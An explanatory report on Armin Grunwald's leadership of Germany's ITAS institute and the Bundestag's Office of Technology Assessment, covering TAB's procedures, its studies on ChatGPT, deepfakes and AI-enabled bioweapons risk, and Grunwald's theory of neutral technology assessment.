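# Armin Grunwald and German technology assessment: his leadership of ITAS and the Bundestag's Office of Technology Assessment

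## Who Armin Grunwald is and what he leads

Armin Grunwald is a German physicist and philosopher who runs two of the country's main institutions for technology assessment (TA), which studies the possible consequences of technologies to inform decisions about them. Since October 1999 he has headed the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), a technical university and national research centre in south-west Germany. Since 2002 he has also headed the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), a scientific unit that ITAS runs for the federal parliament under contract. He also holds a chair in the philosophy and ethics of technology at KIT and is due to retire in 2027.

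### Technology assessment and where it came from

In a technology assessment (TA) study, researchers examine the possible consequences of using a technology that is new or about to spread, such as gene editing or care robots, and what the alternatives are. The field's German name, *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, emphasizes consequences (*Folgen*), while the English name emphasizes the technology.

In Grunwald and Frigo's *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (2026), a long published interview, Grunwald defines TA more abstractly, as a set of "socio-epistemic practices" that enhance "reflexivity" in the shaping and use of technology. "Socio-epistemic" means that TA both produces knowledge and gets people to deliberate over it. "Reflexivity" means, roughly, that decision-makers consider side effects and other options before they decide. He divides TA by audience into work for policymakers,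 for the wider public, and for engineers who are designing something. Policy advice is the best-known branch, though he suspects that engineering would be the largest if every environmental life-cycle analysis counted as TA.

The field itself began with policy advice. The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, when technologies that had looked like plain progress were turning out to have harms that nobody had planned for. Congress also knew far less about these technologies than the executive branch, whose agencies both promoted them and employed the experts on them. Members of Congress therefore depended for their information on the people whose budgets they were voting on, and the new office was meant to narrow the gap in knowledge. Grunwald stresses that the founders were addressing a practical problem in Congress and that scholars supplied theories of TA afterwards.

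On the harms of technology, Grunwald draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that the great ethical problems of modern technology come much more from machines that work as intended than from machines that break. Asbestos insulated well, and the damage to people's lungs appeared decades later. Climate change likewise comes from engines and power plants that run properly. If Jonas is right, ordinary safety testing cannot replace technology assessment (TA), because tests for malfunction miss the harms of technology that works. It also follows that many of the harms TA looks for are slow and hard to see at the time, which makes it difficult to show funders the value of the work.

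The American office closed in 1995, after the Republicans won both houses and Congress cut off its funds. By then several European parliaments had copied the idea, including the Bundestag, which set up TAB in 1990. They kept their offices. Grunwald still calls the American closure an "earthquake" for the field.

### From solid-state physics to Karlsruhe

His route into that field was, in his words, "absolutely not straightforward". He took his doctorate in physics at the University of Cologne in 1987, working on theory and keeping his distance from both experiments and technology. He then went into software because he needed to earn money. The CV on *Prof. Dr. Armin Grunwald*, a page from DeGEval, the evaluation society for German-speaking countries, lists him as a systems specialist at a software company in Cologne from 1987 to 1991. One of his projects was software for luggage handling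 at a new airport.

He found the change from quantum physics to luggage something of a shock, and began studying philosophy as a counterweight. He read the Critical Theory of the German philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, who argued that enlightenment and technical progress can turn against the people they were supposed to free. Grunwald thinks that writing software by day while reading Critical Theory may have given him his lasting interest in the ambivalence of technology. He credits physics with his habit of demanding that every step of an argument be open to checking.

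Grunwald came across the term TA by accident in 1990, at the age of 30, when his local newspaper covered the Bundestag's founding of TAB. The field seemed to him to need exactly the mix of experience he had. In 1991 he got his first job in the field, in the systems analysis department of the German Aerospace Center.

Four years later, when the American office closed in 1995, he decided to leave TA, and he left late that year. A few months afterwards the philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann brought him back to help start the European Academy in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, which studied the consequences of scientific and technological advance. Grunwald was its deputy director from 1996 to 1999 and helped to develop "rational TA" there, an approach that treats disputes over values as open to reasoned argument. He qualified as a professor of philosophy at Marburg in 1998.

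Some sociologists opposed the approach, and Grunwald names Gotthard Bechmann as one of them. Bechmann, a leading critic, worked at ITAS when Grunwald took over the institute in 1999. Grunwald now says the dispute taught him to see the blind spots of both disciplines.

From 1999 to 2007 he led ITAS while also holding a professorship at the University of Freiburg, and in 2007 he moved to the chair at KIT. His other posts are mostly advisory. In 2020 he became co-chair of the national body that monitors Germany's search for a nuclear waste repository, and in 2021 he joined the German Ethics Council.

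### What ITAS is

ITAS grew out of a study group for systems research that Helmut Krauch founded in Heidelberg in 1958. Part of the group moved to the Nuclear Research Center in Karlsruhe in 1975 and became a separate department for applied systems analysis under Herbert Paschen in 1977. The department began running TAB for the Bundestag in 1990. It became an institute with its present name on 1 July 1995, the same year the US Office of Technology Assessment closed. The research center and the University of Karlsruhe merged in 2009 to form KIT.

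The most recent figure for the institute's size is "around 170 employees", from a KIT job advertisement in early 2026. An older figure of a little over 110 counts only researchers, so the two need not conflict.

The institute's research is broader than its name suggests. In November 2026, its website listed 14 research groups in the menu of a news page, *Auszeichnung für ITAS-Professorin* (Moosmueller, 2026). Energy has the most groups, with separate ones on sustainable energy technologies, the social side of energy futures and the analysis of energy systems. Other groups study digital technologies, mobility, health, the bioeconomy, radioactive waste and the resilience of urban forests, and one works on the philosophy of technology and of TA itself. Staff backgrounds range from engineering and the natural sciences to sociology and philosophy, according to WiHoforschung, a German portal for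 research on science and higher education.

Two recent appointments show the range of backgrounds at ITAS. KIT's *Newly Appointed Professors 2026* (2026) lists Nadine Fleischhut, a psychologist who studies how people decide under extreme weather and climate risks, and Daniel Sloot, who uses surveys and experiments to measure how citizens respond to the energy transition. Neither trained in technology assessment (TA), which is fairly typical of a field that recruits from many disciplines. That may be starting to change. KIT has offered TA as a minor for some time, and since 2025 students in several bachelor's programmes have been able to take it as a major.

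### Who pays and who picks the subjects

ITAS gets what Grunwald calls considerable basic funding from the Helmholtz Association, Germany's largest research organisation, to which KIT belongs. This funding pays for staff whether or not a client has ordered a study. Researchers can therefore take up a subject because it looks important, and nobody outside the institute can cancel a project because its findings are unwelcome. Grunwald says this gives ITAS "a lot of freedom" in setting its agenda.

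Funding limits this freedom. The money comes through large Helmholtz research programmes. According to KIT's advertisement, the institute's work on social and technical change is central to two of them, one on the design of energy systems and one on digital futures. That probably explains some of the research groups' emphasis on energy. ITAS also depends on competitive grants. Grunwald's CV lists external funds averaging about €4 million a year, without a breakdown by funder, and highlights projects for the European Union and the federal research ministry, along with Helmholtz alliances.

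Parliament chooses the subjects that TAB studies. In July 2026, ITAS (2026) announced that the Bundestag's Research Committee had approved a new set of TAB projects on artificial intelligence, health and sustainable technologies, chosen from proposals by all the parliamentary groups and the specialist committees. TAB's researchers then carry out the studies independently. ITAS, which Grunwald also leads, can choose its own research questions, although the two bodies share largely the same academic base.

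Grunwald is strictest about company money. He says there is a consensus at ITAS that the institute must not become dependent on private companies, "e.g. by accepting huge projects funded by automobile or other companies". His wording leaves room for smaller industrial projects, but he gives no threshold. He is also wary of joint projects with engineers, however they are funded. If TA researchers find that an innovation is uncompetitive or bad for the environment, their partners may want to suppress the result or push them out of the project.

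He has also described pressure from above. In the 1990s German politicians worried about economic competitiveness, and "innovation" became a fashionable word in titles. Around 2000 the federal research ministry renamed its TA activities "Innovation and Technology Analyses". The chief executive of the Karlsruhe research centre, Grunwald's superior at the time, advised him to rename ITAS as "something with innovation". The institute kept its name, but the pressure had some effect, since TAB soon added innovation studies to what it offered the Bundestag. Grunwald puts the episode down to the spirit of the age and thinks TA benefited from taking up the subject. A less favourable reading is that TA gave in on substance and resisted only the change of name. It is unclear from his account which reading is closer to the truth, because he does not say what, if anything, TAB stopped doing to make room.

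In more than 20 years at the two institutions, he had "not extremely many but several" conflicts, including some with other institute directors at KIT and with members of the Bundestag. He concluded that both sides should agree on the conditions beforehand, above all the right to publish, and that it is better to turn down a doubtful project than to accept it and hope that things improve.

All of this comes from Grunwald himself, and he names no opponents and describes no specific cases. His interviewer, Giovanni Frigo, works at the institute Grunwald heads, as the two disclose. The interview is good evidence of how Grunwald thinks about independence, but weaker evidence of how often ITAS or TAB has had to defend it, or how successfully.

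He is franker about a subtler risk. He argues that TA has to be part of "the system", by which he means parliamentary democracy and the existing economy, to have influence, and that this makes the system's basic convictions hard to criticise. Researchers who questioned economic growth, for example, might provoke resistance and lose funds, and fear of this could lead them to censor themselves. There is some evidence against this at ITAS. In the same July 2026 newsletter, the institute promoted a new anthology from its own staff with the message that capitalism both causes the climate crisis and profits from it, which suggests that ITAS is willing to criticise the economic system. Still, one book can't show much about self-censorship, because there is no record of studies that nobody dared to propose. The book also comes from ITAS, which has basic funding, so it doesn't show what happens at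 TAB.

The field's history also suggests that public funders threaten its survival more than companies do, and refusing car makers' money does not protect an institute when a government loses interest. Grunwald recalls the loss of two institutions as earthquakes, and public funders ended both. Congress closed the American office. The other was the state-financed TA Academy of Baden-Württemberg, then the flagship of German TA. He dates its closure to 2002, the year he took over TAB.

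### The succession

Grunwald's retirement therefore affects two institutions, and the succession is clearer at ITAS than at the Office of Technology Assessment. KIT began looking for a successor in good time, advertising a permanent full professorship titled *University Professorship (W3) "Technology Assessment and Technology Governance"* with a closing date of 18 March 2026. A job site's summary of the advertisement lists "assume leadership" at ITAS as the first task, so the post very probably includes heading the institute, though the summary may be worded more loosely than KIT's own text.

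The profile of the new chair differs a little from Grunwald's. His chair is in philosophy, while the new one is in TA itself. KIT asked for expertise in TA's concepts and methods, including their ethical dimension, in the governance of complex transformations, and in the relation between science and politics. A political scientist or sociologist could fit this description as easily as a philosopher.

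There is no sign yet of an appointment. KIT's list of new professors for 2026, which runs to November, includes nobody for this chair. The closest match by subject is Jakob Edler, who became professor for the governance of transformative innovation in August, but he belongs to a different KIT institute. The list covers professors who have taken up their posts, so KIT may well have chosen someone who has not started. ITAS's July newsletter mentioned no change in leadership, and its website lists Grunwald as head and Constanze Scherz as his deputy, on a page last updated in April 2025.

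Neither KIT nor the Bundestag seems to have announced who will lead TAB after Grunwald. KIT expects the new professor to continue the institute's "institutionalized policy advice", a phrase that would cover TAB but also the studies ITAS does for the European Parliament. The advertisement does not mention TAB by name. It would be natural for the next head of ITAS to take both jobs, as Grunwald did, but this would not happen automatically. Grunwald ran ITAS for more than two years before he became head of TAB.

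## How TAB advises parliament and what its advice has changed

The next head of TAB will inherit rules that have hardly changed since 1990. In *Science Advice to Parliaments*, Grunwald (2026) credits these rules with the office's survival. They are based on a division of labour in which members of parliament (MPs) choose the questions, scientists answer them without interference, and MPs decide what to do.

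There are good reasons for this arrangement. Politicians should set the agenda because deciding which problems are urgent is a political judgement, and advice on a question that nobody in parliament asked will probably go unread. Nobody should tell the researchers what to find, because an answer made to order is no use to the people who ordered it. Politicians should make the final choice because it depends on values and goals, which science cannot optimise and for which voters can hold only politicians to account. A party that dislikes a finding can then accept the facts and still vote against the policy.

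Grunwald wants to prevent politicians from thinking they can order convenient results, and scientists from thinking they can make policy by giving advice. He borrows a comparison between advisers and mapmakers, who draw the possible routes and let others choose. Kai Gehring, a former chair of the Research Committee, says on TAB's *About us* page that all the party groups commission and adopt the reports together, so they can argue about technology "on a common factual basis".

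### A contract with an outside institute

The Bundestag took 16 years to settle on this arrangement. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), then in opposition, proposed an assessment office in 1973, and two study commissions worked on the idea in the 1980s. By 1989 the parties had three rival designs. The Social Democrats wanted a scientific unit of about 15 people inside the Bundestag, and the Greens wanted a foundation under MPs and outside experts. The governing CDU/CSU and Free Democrats preferred to hire an outside research institution. They used their majority to pass that plan on 16 November 1989, although the office now runs on consensus.

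The contract with the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe followed in August 1990, at first for a three-year trial. Parliament made the arrangement permanent in March 1993. Grunwald recalls that many experts expected the experiment to fail fairly quickly.

The Bundestag puts the job of running TAB out to tender every five years. The committee awarded the current contract in June 2023, unanimously by Grunwald's account, and it runs until 31 August 2028. KIT shares some of the work with two partners, the Institute for Futures Studies and Technology Assessment (IZT) and the technology consultancy VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik. KIT appoints the head of TAB in consultation with the committee, and whoever succeeds Grunwald in 2027 may have only about a year before the contract ends.

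Grunwald thinks having to reapply has kept TAB flexible. The office has changed its partners and products. Its early reports typically ran to several hundred pages, and it now also offers short studies, topic briefs and "foresight" reports on the weak points of infrastructure. But ITAS or its predecessor has won every tender since 1990. The Bundestag's power to end the contract every five years might also make TAB timid.

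The contract partly protects TAB from pressure. It commits TAB to scientific independence and ideological neutrality, and the head is responsible for both. KIT's executive board cannot give the head instructions about TAB's work, a rule meant to stop KIT from using TAB to lobby for itself. According to TAB, the Bundestag cannot give instructions to the head or the staff either.

The rule against lobbying mattered in at least one recent case, when TAB published a conclusion that an office lobbying for KIT would have been unlikely to publish. KIT is one of Germany's main centres for research on nuclear fusion. In January 2025 TAB published a study of fusion power plants, which concluded that no relevant contribution to the energy transition or to climate targets is in sight, according to the activity report for 2024 and 2025 (TAB, 2026).

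### The rapporteurs and the meaning of approval

The Research Committee is TAB's client in parliament. Each party group in the Bundestag names one rapporteur, and the rapporteurs normally meet TAB every month. They prepare all the committee's decisions on TAB, from the choice of subjects to the approval of finished reports.

When the committee approves a TAB report, it confirms only that TAB has delivered what parliament ordered, and takes no position on the content. The political argument starts afterwards. The Bundestag's *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (2026), the printed version of a TAB study, is an example. The committee's chair and five rapporteurs signed the foreword, among them MPs from the Left and the far-right AfD. They agreed that the study gives the Bundestag a sound basis of information, but remained free to disagree about what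 to do.

The separation is not complete, because the rapporteurs also review and comment on the final report before recommending approval. TAB writes that the consensus principle covers approval as well as the choice of subjects, so a single group could in principle hold up a report it disliked. Grunwald mentions no case of this, and TAB has delivered more than 200 reports. He says that a clear boundary prevents encroachment, but I would expect politicians to test that boundary during review and approval.

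### From fifty requests to twelve projects

A new selection round starts about every 18 months. In recent rounds the Bundestag's committees and party groups have sent in 40 to 50 requests, but TAB has the resources for around 12 projects. Its staff examine whether each request is feasible and what a study could look like, then propose a list. The rapporteurs discuss the subjects with TAB and look for a consensus, and the committee formally decides.

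Parliament supplies every subject, but TAB's researchers influence which ones are studied because they draft the shortlist. MPs can change the draft, and Grunwald says they sometimes do.

Karl Lauterbach, the committee's chair, opened the latest round in spring 2026. Around 50 proposals came in, and on 24 June the committee approved the programme for 2026/27. TAB will carry out three full TA projects and nine short studies by the end of 2027, and will turn six more subjects into topic briefs. The previous list dated from July 2024, so this round came after almost two years, with an early election in between. The new programme's work on AI covers:

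- the effects of AI on culture and the media, and on the humanities, cultural studies and social sciences
- the use of AI in healthcare
- the potential and risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own
- "Law as Code", the drafting of laws in a form that computers can process.

The rest of the programme ranges from antibiotic resistance and microplastics to deep geothermal energy and research with both civilian and military uses.

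TAB's studies are selected by consensus because the governing parties hold the majority in the committees and could otherwise reject any study that might embarrass a minister. Grunwald says the consensus rule stops them from suppressing the opposition's requests.

This protection is indirect. Consensus also gives the governing parties a veto, which they can use against a single awkward subject. An opposition group can respond by refusing to agree to the whole list until it includes something the group wants. That bargaining probably works well when there are a dozen places on the list to share out, but it would work much worse with two or three.

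The consensus rule allows one parliamentary group to keep a subject off the agenda. About three in four requests do not become projects. TAB's announcement of the new programme names only the successful ones, so readers cannot tell which of the others failed for lack of money and which for lack of agreement. The AfD also has a veto, although Grunwald writes that the rise of populist parties has not yet harmed TAB. Past programmes do not seem to have avoided controversy, since they included studies of autonomous weapons, gene drives and surveillance technology. A group may also accept a controversial subject but insist on a narrower question, which would be harder to notice. Grunwald says the search for consensus sometimes shifts the themes, but he gives no examples.

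### What TAB has told parliament about AI

TAB produced its study of ChatGPT quickly. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, the committee commissioned the study on 10 February 2023, and the study appeared on 21 April. The study, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht 2023), outlines how language models had developed, where people might use them and what the effects might be. According to Helmholtz's *Generative AI*, an interview with Albrecht, it found that chatbots make cheating in education easier but also make knowledge more accessible.

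This was a background paper by one researcher, and it reached MPs while schools were still working out how to respond. TAB's more thorough follow-up, a separate project on AI in education, has been slow. It examines how AI can support teaching and learning and which legal, ethical and organisational problems come with it. TAB planned to finish in 2026, but its *News* page for the year listed no such report by 10 November.

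The study of deepfakes took longer still, more than three years, although it was a "short study" of a fast-moving technology. Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos that look or sound genuine but were made or altered with AI. The Bundestag's digital committee asked for the study, and work began in 2022. TAB reviewed the research literature and commissioned a legal opinion from two law professors, Christoph Busch and Jan Oster. They delivered it in June 2023, but because of staff changes, TAB didn't evaluate it until 2024. A third lawyer then commented on the draft, and TAB updated the text in August 2025. The committee approved it that December, and TAB announced its publication on 2 March 2026.

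The main finding is that Germany has no law specifically on deepfakes, but that existing law covers many cases. Victims can rely on image and personality rights, copyright and data protection law, and some criminal provisions also apply. TAB found gaps in the protection of adults against sexualised deepfakes, in protection against discrimination, and in the rules for police use. Enforcement is a problem even where the law is clear. The makers often work from abroad or under false names, and victims report that the authorities are reluctant to prosecute.

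According to the Bundestag paper, deepfakes had appeared in many election campaigns without any notable effect so far, though experts still saw great danger. The paper also reported that detection software was less reliable than its reputation suggested. Published detection rates reach 99 per cent, but when the Swiss TA office tested several detectors, they missed fakes and flagged genuine videos as false. Such tools could therefore damage trust in real footage.

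The options fall mostly into technology, law and education. Parliament could support better detection and ways of marking authentic material, such as digital watermarks. It could close the legal gaps and pay for advice centres for victims. Schools and media could teach people to be more careful, and parties could promise not to use deepfakes against each other. The most contested question is whether to create a new criminal offence. TAB described a bill on this from the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, and said the question should be weighed carefully.

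In the third study, TAB examined whether AI makes biological weapons easier to develop. The Bundestag's defence committee requested the project, which ran from September 2024 to April 2026. TAB evaluated the existing studies and the scientific debate. TAB's *AI and biotechnology* (2026), published in August, concludes that it is still unclear whether AI significantly lowers the barriers. On present evidence, TAB considers this particularly unlikely for individuals without specialist knowledge and laboratory experience. It also stresses that future developments are uncertain.

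TAB nevertheless discussed precautions, because the possible harm is so large. The law could require companies that make synthetic gene sequences to screen their orders. Access to especially powerful biological AI models could depend on the level of risk. Governments could strengthen international controls and prepare better for pandemics. TAB also recommends monitoring the field continuously, which seems sensible because new models could quickly make its conclusion outdated. MPs and experts discussed the findings at a public hearing on 8 July 2026.

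Grunwald writes that TAB's reports, as a rule, set out alternative courses of action and discuss their consequences. Kehl, Albrecht, Riousset and colleagues were more critical in *Goodbye Expert-Based Policy Advice?* (2021), which analysed the reports of 30 TAB projects on digitalisation, from 1995 to 2021. Many of the options read like recommendations, with phrases such as "should be done". The reports tended not to examine in much depth what an option would cost, what side effects it might have or how far it would achieve its goal.

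All four authors disclosed that they worked at TAB, so I would discount their praise for the office's trustworthiness, but not their criticism, which they had no obvious reason to invent. The sample ends in 2021 and covers only digital subjects, so later reports may be better. The gap still matters to Grunwald's position, because listing options without their downsides leaves the hardest part of the work to the politicians.

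### What the advice has changed

Grunwald says that TAB's studies only occasionally feed directly into Bundestag decisions and more often help parties form a view on a subject where they do not have one yet. For example, MPs have used TAB reports as source material for plenary debates on food waste and data mining. Grunwald also cites three cases of more direct influence.

In the first case, nanotechnology, Grunwald says TAB's study led the Bundestag in 2003 to call on the government to promote nanotoxicology, research into the health risks of very small particles. TAB's publication list *Digital society and economy* includes a summary of the study from the same year, so the timing fits. Grunwald does not say how much of this research the government then funded, or whether it would have funded it anyway.

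In 2011 TAB published its best-known study, on what would happen in a long power cut across a large part of Germany. It found that many people would die after only a few days. Grunwald writes that the authorities then reviewed all the affected areas of civil protection and took measures to better protect people and infrastructure. This is plausible because the study dealt with a specific danger that particular authorities were responsible for. But he names no measure, authority or date, so the claim is hard to check.

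The summer-time case is a weaker example of TAB's influence. In March 2019 the European Parliament voted by 410 to 192 to end the twice-yearly clock change in 2021 and let each country choose between permanent summer time and permanent winter time. The vote settled only the parliament's position on a draft law, which also needs the agreement of the member states' governments, and they have not agreed. Grunwald therefore overstates the result when he writes that the Christian Democrats passed TAB's study of the clock change to the European Parliament, where it led in 2019 to the abolition of Central European Summer Time, subject to agreement among the member states.

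Grunwald's proviso therefore undoes most of the claim. TAB's influence on the vote is also doubtful. The draft came from the European Commission, which had held an online consultation in 2018 in which 84 per cent of about 4.6 million respondents wanted to end the clock change. TAB's study may well have persuaded some German politicians, but there was plenty of pressure without it.

All three accounts come from Grunwald, who runs the office, and in his passage on impact he cites only TAB's website and the blackout study itself. The activity report is also TAB's own account of its impact. TAB reports that its work on recycled materials contributed to talks on a national circular economy strategy, and that its study of cybersecurity in the food supply led to discussions with federal and state authorities. It also reports more than 75,000 website visitors in 2025, up from about 50,000 the year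 before, but acknowledges that its usage figures do not show how closely anyone engages with the content.

The Bundestag's own conduct is better evidence, though the Bundestag is TAB's client and not an independent evaluator. Parliament has kept the office through several changes of government, and the committee's last renewal was unanimous. This supports Grunwald's claim that parties with very different views find the service worth having, but it does not show which laws would be different without TAB.

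TAB's deepfakes report is unlikely to have prompted Germany's spring 2026 proposal for a law against sexualised deepfakes, although it had pointed to the gap. *Germany proposes law to ban sexualized deepfakes after scandal*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, links the proposal to a scandal. The Bundesrat had also passed its own deepfakes bill in July 2024 and again in July 2025, before TAB's report was finished. The report may still have helped MPs to judge the proposal, which is the indirect kind of influence that Grunwald mostly claims.

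Even that indirect influence depends on MPs knowing that TAB exists. Grunwald says 60 to 80 per cent of the committee's members are new after each election, and that most of these new members have never heard of the office. After the early election of 2025, the rapporteurs' monthly meetings did not resume until September.

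## Grunwald's theory of technology assessment and the dispute over neutrality

TAB sets out options and leaves the choice to parliament. In *Technology Assessment or Ethics of Technology?* (1999), written three years before he took over the office, Grunwald noted that TAB's statutes rule out prescriptive recommendations. He argued, however, that in practice researchers cannot strictly separate describing from prescribing, because the terms they choose already carry judgements. Researchers who call embryos "surplus", for example, have started to take a position.

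The remark was part of a larger argument about two groups of scholars who wanted to advise politicians on technology but mostly ignored each other. Moral philosophers had what he called an operational deficit, meaning they knew too little about how engineers develop technology and how politicians decide on it. TA researchers, mostly sociologists and economists, knew a good deal about both but had a normative deficit, because they had no reasoned way to say which outcome was better. Grunwald concluded that each group had what the other lacked. He added that ethics is needed only where people disagree about morals, and that elsewhere a cost-benefit analysis may be enough. This distinction can be hard to apply, because people often disagree about whether a question is a moral one.

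The most radical objection to bringing in ethics came from the systems theory of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. On this view, modern society consists of separate systems such as science, law and the economy, each of which follows its own logic, and nobody is in charge of the whole. A philosopher's call for responsible technology therefore has no particular addressee. In *Technology assessment*, an older essay reissued in English in 2025, Grunwald agrees that appeals to the conscience of individual engineers lose force when responsibility is spread over very many people. But he replies that governments steer technology anyway, as they did when they brought in lead-free petrol and then catalytic converters, so it makes sense to help them do it better. He adds that ethics does not have to wait for reliable forecasts, since people can argue about whether to send humans into space without predicting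 every effect of doing so.

### Rational TA and its three tests

Grunwald tried to join the two sides through rational TA, which he helped to develop under Gethmann in the late 1990s. It draws on the American philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who distinguished the rationality of beliefs, of means and of ends. If a nursing home is considering robots, for example, researchers can ask whether the robots really save staff time (a belief), whether buying them is a good way to relieve the staff (a means), and whether a nursing home should aim to save time (an end). TAB's own study of care robots also raised the question of ends. According to Grunwald and Frigo, it led to the issue of what society understands by good care, which goes well beyond the efficiency of the care system.

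Few people doubt that experts can reason about beliefs and means, but people disagreed about whether ends can also be reasoned about or must be left to bargaining or majority taste. Grunwald defends a fairly modest version of the claim that they can. In his view, any such discussion needs a "pre-deliberative agreement" on some values or goals, and its result holds only for people who accept that starting point. Rational TA therefore had more to offer people who already agreed on a good deal than people who did not.

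Grunwald has not used the name "rational technology assessment" for more than ten years, perhaps 15. The word "rational" reminded people of the planners of the 1960s and of rule by experts, and it implied that everyone else in the field was irrational. He also now thinks the approach underestimated how hard it is to separate knowledge, values, and hopes and fears about the future in disputes about technology.

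### Results in the form of "if" and "then"

In Grunwald's mature theory, TA has three elements. Anticipation means looking at possible consequences, including unintended ones. Inclusion means bringing in the knowledge and values of the people affected. Complexity management means deciding what is relevant and justifying what is left out, which researchers have to do because every project has a deadline and a budget.

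Grunwald takes the idea of inclusion from two philosophers of democracy. For the American pragmatist John Dewey, democracy is the way people regulate the indirect consequences of what others do, and everyone should count as capable of having a say. Jürgen Habermas held that people should settle public questions by exchanging reasons as equals. Grunwald would therefore refuse to call a dictator's study of surveillance equipment TA, even if it were competent and covered the equipment's unintended effects, because the people under surveillance had no part in it and its purpose cannot be justified.

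The results of TA, in this theory, are chains of "if" and "then". Grunwald mentions nanoparticles that make food keep longer as a question concrete enough for specific advice, though he does not work out a chain for it. With made-up facts, one might look like this:

- If the particles add several days to a product's shelf life, and households throw less away as a result, then food waste falls.
- If some of the particles pass from the gut into the body, and nobody has studied what they do there over many years, then the long-term risk is unknown.
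- If parliament holds that consumers should not bear an unknown risk for the sake of less waste, then manufacturers should have to show that the product is safe before they sell it.
- If parliament holds that adults may accept such a risk as long as they know about it, then a clear label is enough.

Scientists can test the claims about shelf life and the gut. They can also check whether a given rule follows from a given answer about whether consumers ought to bear an unknown risk, but they cannot test that answer itself. Grunwald says TA has no mandate to adopt the premises of such an argument, the "if", because that is a matter for democratic decision. He is right about the value premises but not the factual ones, since a vote cannot determine whether a particle is harmless.

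The chain also leaves out the factory workers who might breathe the particles in. Every step could be valid and the whole could still favour the manufacturer, because somebody has to choose which premises to include. Grunwald's safeguard, which he takes from the philosopher Helen Longino, is to state every premise openly and invite criticism from other scientists, interest groups and citizens with no direct stake. How well this works depends on who reads the drafts. TAB has not always met this standard. Its own staff found in 2021 that many of its options on digitalisation read like recommendations, and a bare recommendation leaves out the premises it depends on.

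### Neither too early nor too late

Any such chain needs some knowledge of consequences, which may arrive too late to be useful. David Collingridge's control dilemma is the classic statement of this problem. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what it will do. By the time its effects are known, so much money and effort has gone into it that changing course is hardly feasible.

Grunwald called the dilemma "exaggerated" in a 2010 article and still thinks so. He argues that TA would be impossible if the dilemma were strictly true, yet people do it all the time. He thinks assessment always takes place somewhere between the early and late moments that the dilemma treats as the only two, and that its method should change with what is known. Researchers begin by clarifying what a technology is supposed to be and why it matters to people. Once products and uses come into view,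 they can write scenarios and discuss rules. Later, when engineers are choosing between designs, researchers can work on the designs directly.

This is a good answer to the claim that assessment is impossible, but a weaker one to Collingridge, whose dilemma is about control. Researchers always have something useful to study, but it may be too late for anyone to act on what they find. Grunwald grants that, in the earliest stage, the half of the dilemma about missing knowledge "fully applies".

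Grunwald encountered that early stage in nanotechnology, which works with matter at the scale of molecules. Some 20 to 25 years ago, MPs in Britain and Germany, along with several ministries, wanted advice on it. There were almost no products or data, so neither an environmental impact assessment nor an ordinary risk assessment was feasible. But there were plenty of visions, some of which came close to promising paradise. Researchers therefore studied the visions, under the name "vision assessment", and asked what was new in them and what was at stake for whom. About a decade later, Grunwald named the wider method hermeneutic TA, where "hermeneutic" refers to the interpretation of meaning. He and others have since used the approach on synthetic biology, climate engineering and the "enhancement" of human beings, which people were also arguing about long before there was much to measure.

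By Grunwald's account, this work prepared the way for regulators to assess nanoproducts by their standard procedures, as they now can. But those procedures needed toxicological data as well as clearer concepts, so it is hard to tell how much the study of visions contributed. The later progress is easier to connect with the Bundestag's 2003 call for research into the health risks of nanoparticles, which Grunwald credits to TAB. Calling for the missing research also seems a sensible response to the early half of the dilemma. Hermeneutic TA may have helped people see which research was missing, though Grunwald does not make that argument.

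The reply to Collingridge also depends on a middle period long enough for TA to do its work. Grunwald concedes that such a period may not last, because careful analysis takes time while digitalisation and global competition shorten the cycle of innovation. If innovation keeps accelerating, he says, TA could always come too late, which would be "the ultimate victory of technology determinism". He insists that this is not a prediction. But his only remedy is that TA should pay attention to the pace of technology and of government, which is closer to a description of the problem than a solution.

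TAB's record somewhat supports the worry. The office produced its overview of ChatGPT in ten weeks, but took more than three years, partly because of staff changes, to complete a study of deepfakes that weighed what parliament could do. If fast technologies leave time only for overviews, Grunwald's claim that TA is never too late would be true only in a limited sense.

### The honest broker

The if/then form fits the role Grunwald wants for TA in politics, the "honest broker". The American political scientist Roger Pielke uses this term for an adviser who widens and explains the options, in contrast to an "issue advocate", who argues for one of them. Grunwald prefers the broker because he fears a "TA knows best" attitude. He sees that attitude in academies of science, which often tell politicians what to do.

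Grunwald argues that advisers can have an effect without recommending anything. Choosing a question can be enough, and he says that TAB's blackout study had an impact before its results were published. Adding an option can have a greater effect, because politicians and companies like to claim that there is no alternative to what they want, and a report that describes three alternatives makes the claim look like self-interest. He calls this the "subversive" side of the broker's role. A report also gives arguments for and against each option, so it does not present them as equally good.

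All of this assumes that arguments have some influence in politics. Grunwald knows that some people will find him too idealistic, and he admits that power and lobbying play a strong part. He offers little evidence beyond his own conviction that reasons sometimes prevail.

Critics have suspected almost since the field began that neutral advice hides a kind of politics. Grunwald sums up the sociologist Brian Wynne's 1975 critique, *The rhetoric of consensus politics*, as the charge that TA was technocratic, meaning that it put experts in the place of politics. He traces such criticism to TA's closeness to power, and thinks that offering alternatives is the best protection. Alternatives do protect against an expert who announces a single correct solution, but they are less useful when experts draw up the list, which was the problem with the missing factory workers.

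### "Technology assessment has politics"

In *Breaking the myth of neutrality* (2018), Pierre Delvenne and Céline Parotte of the University of Liège in Belgium went much further. They were writing after a run of successes for populist and far-right parties, including the AfD's entry into the Bundestag in 2017. They argue that TA has always been political, because it favours public participation and a certain idea of a good society. One of their examples is a European TA project's report on ageing, which urged policymakers to "establish a mentality and culture for volunteering", a goal that is hardly neutral even if many people would like it.

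They also argue that neutrality does not protect TA institutions. The US Office of Technology Assessment had a board with equal numbers from both parties, and Republicans still accused it of bias when they closed it in 1995. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, all parties except the Greens approved abolishing the parliament's TA institute, whose work was well regarded but which nobody had a strong reason to fight for.

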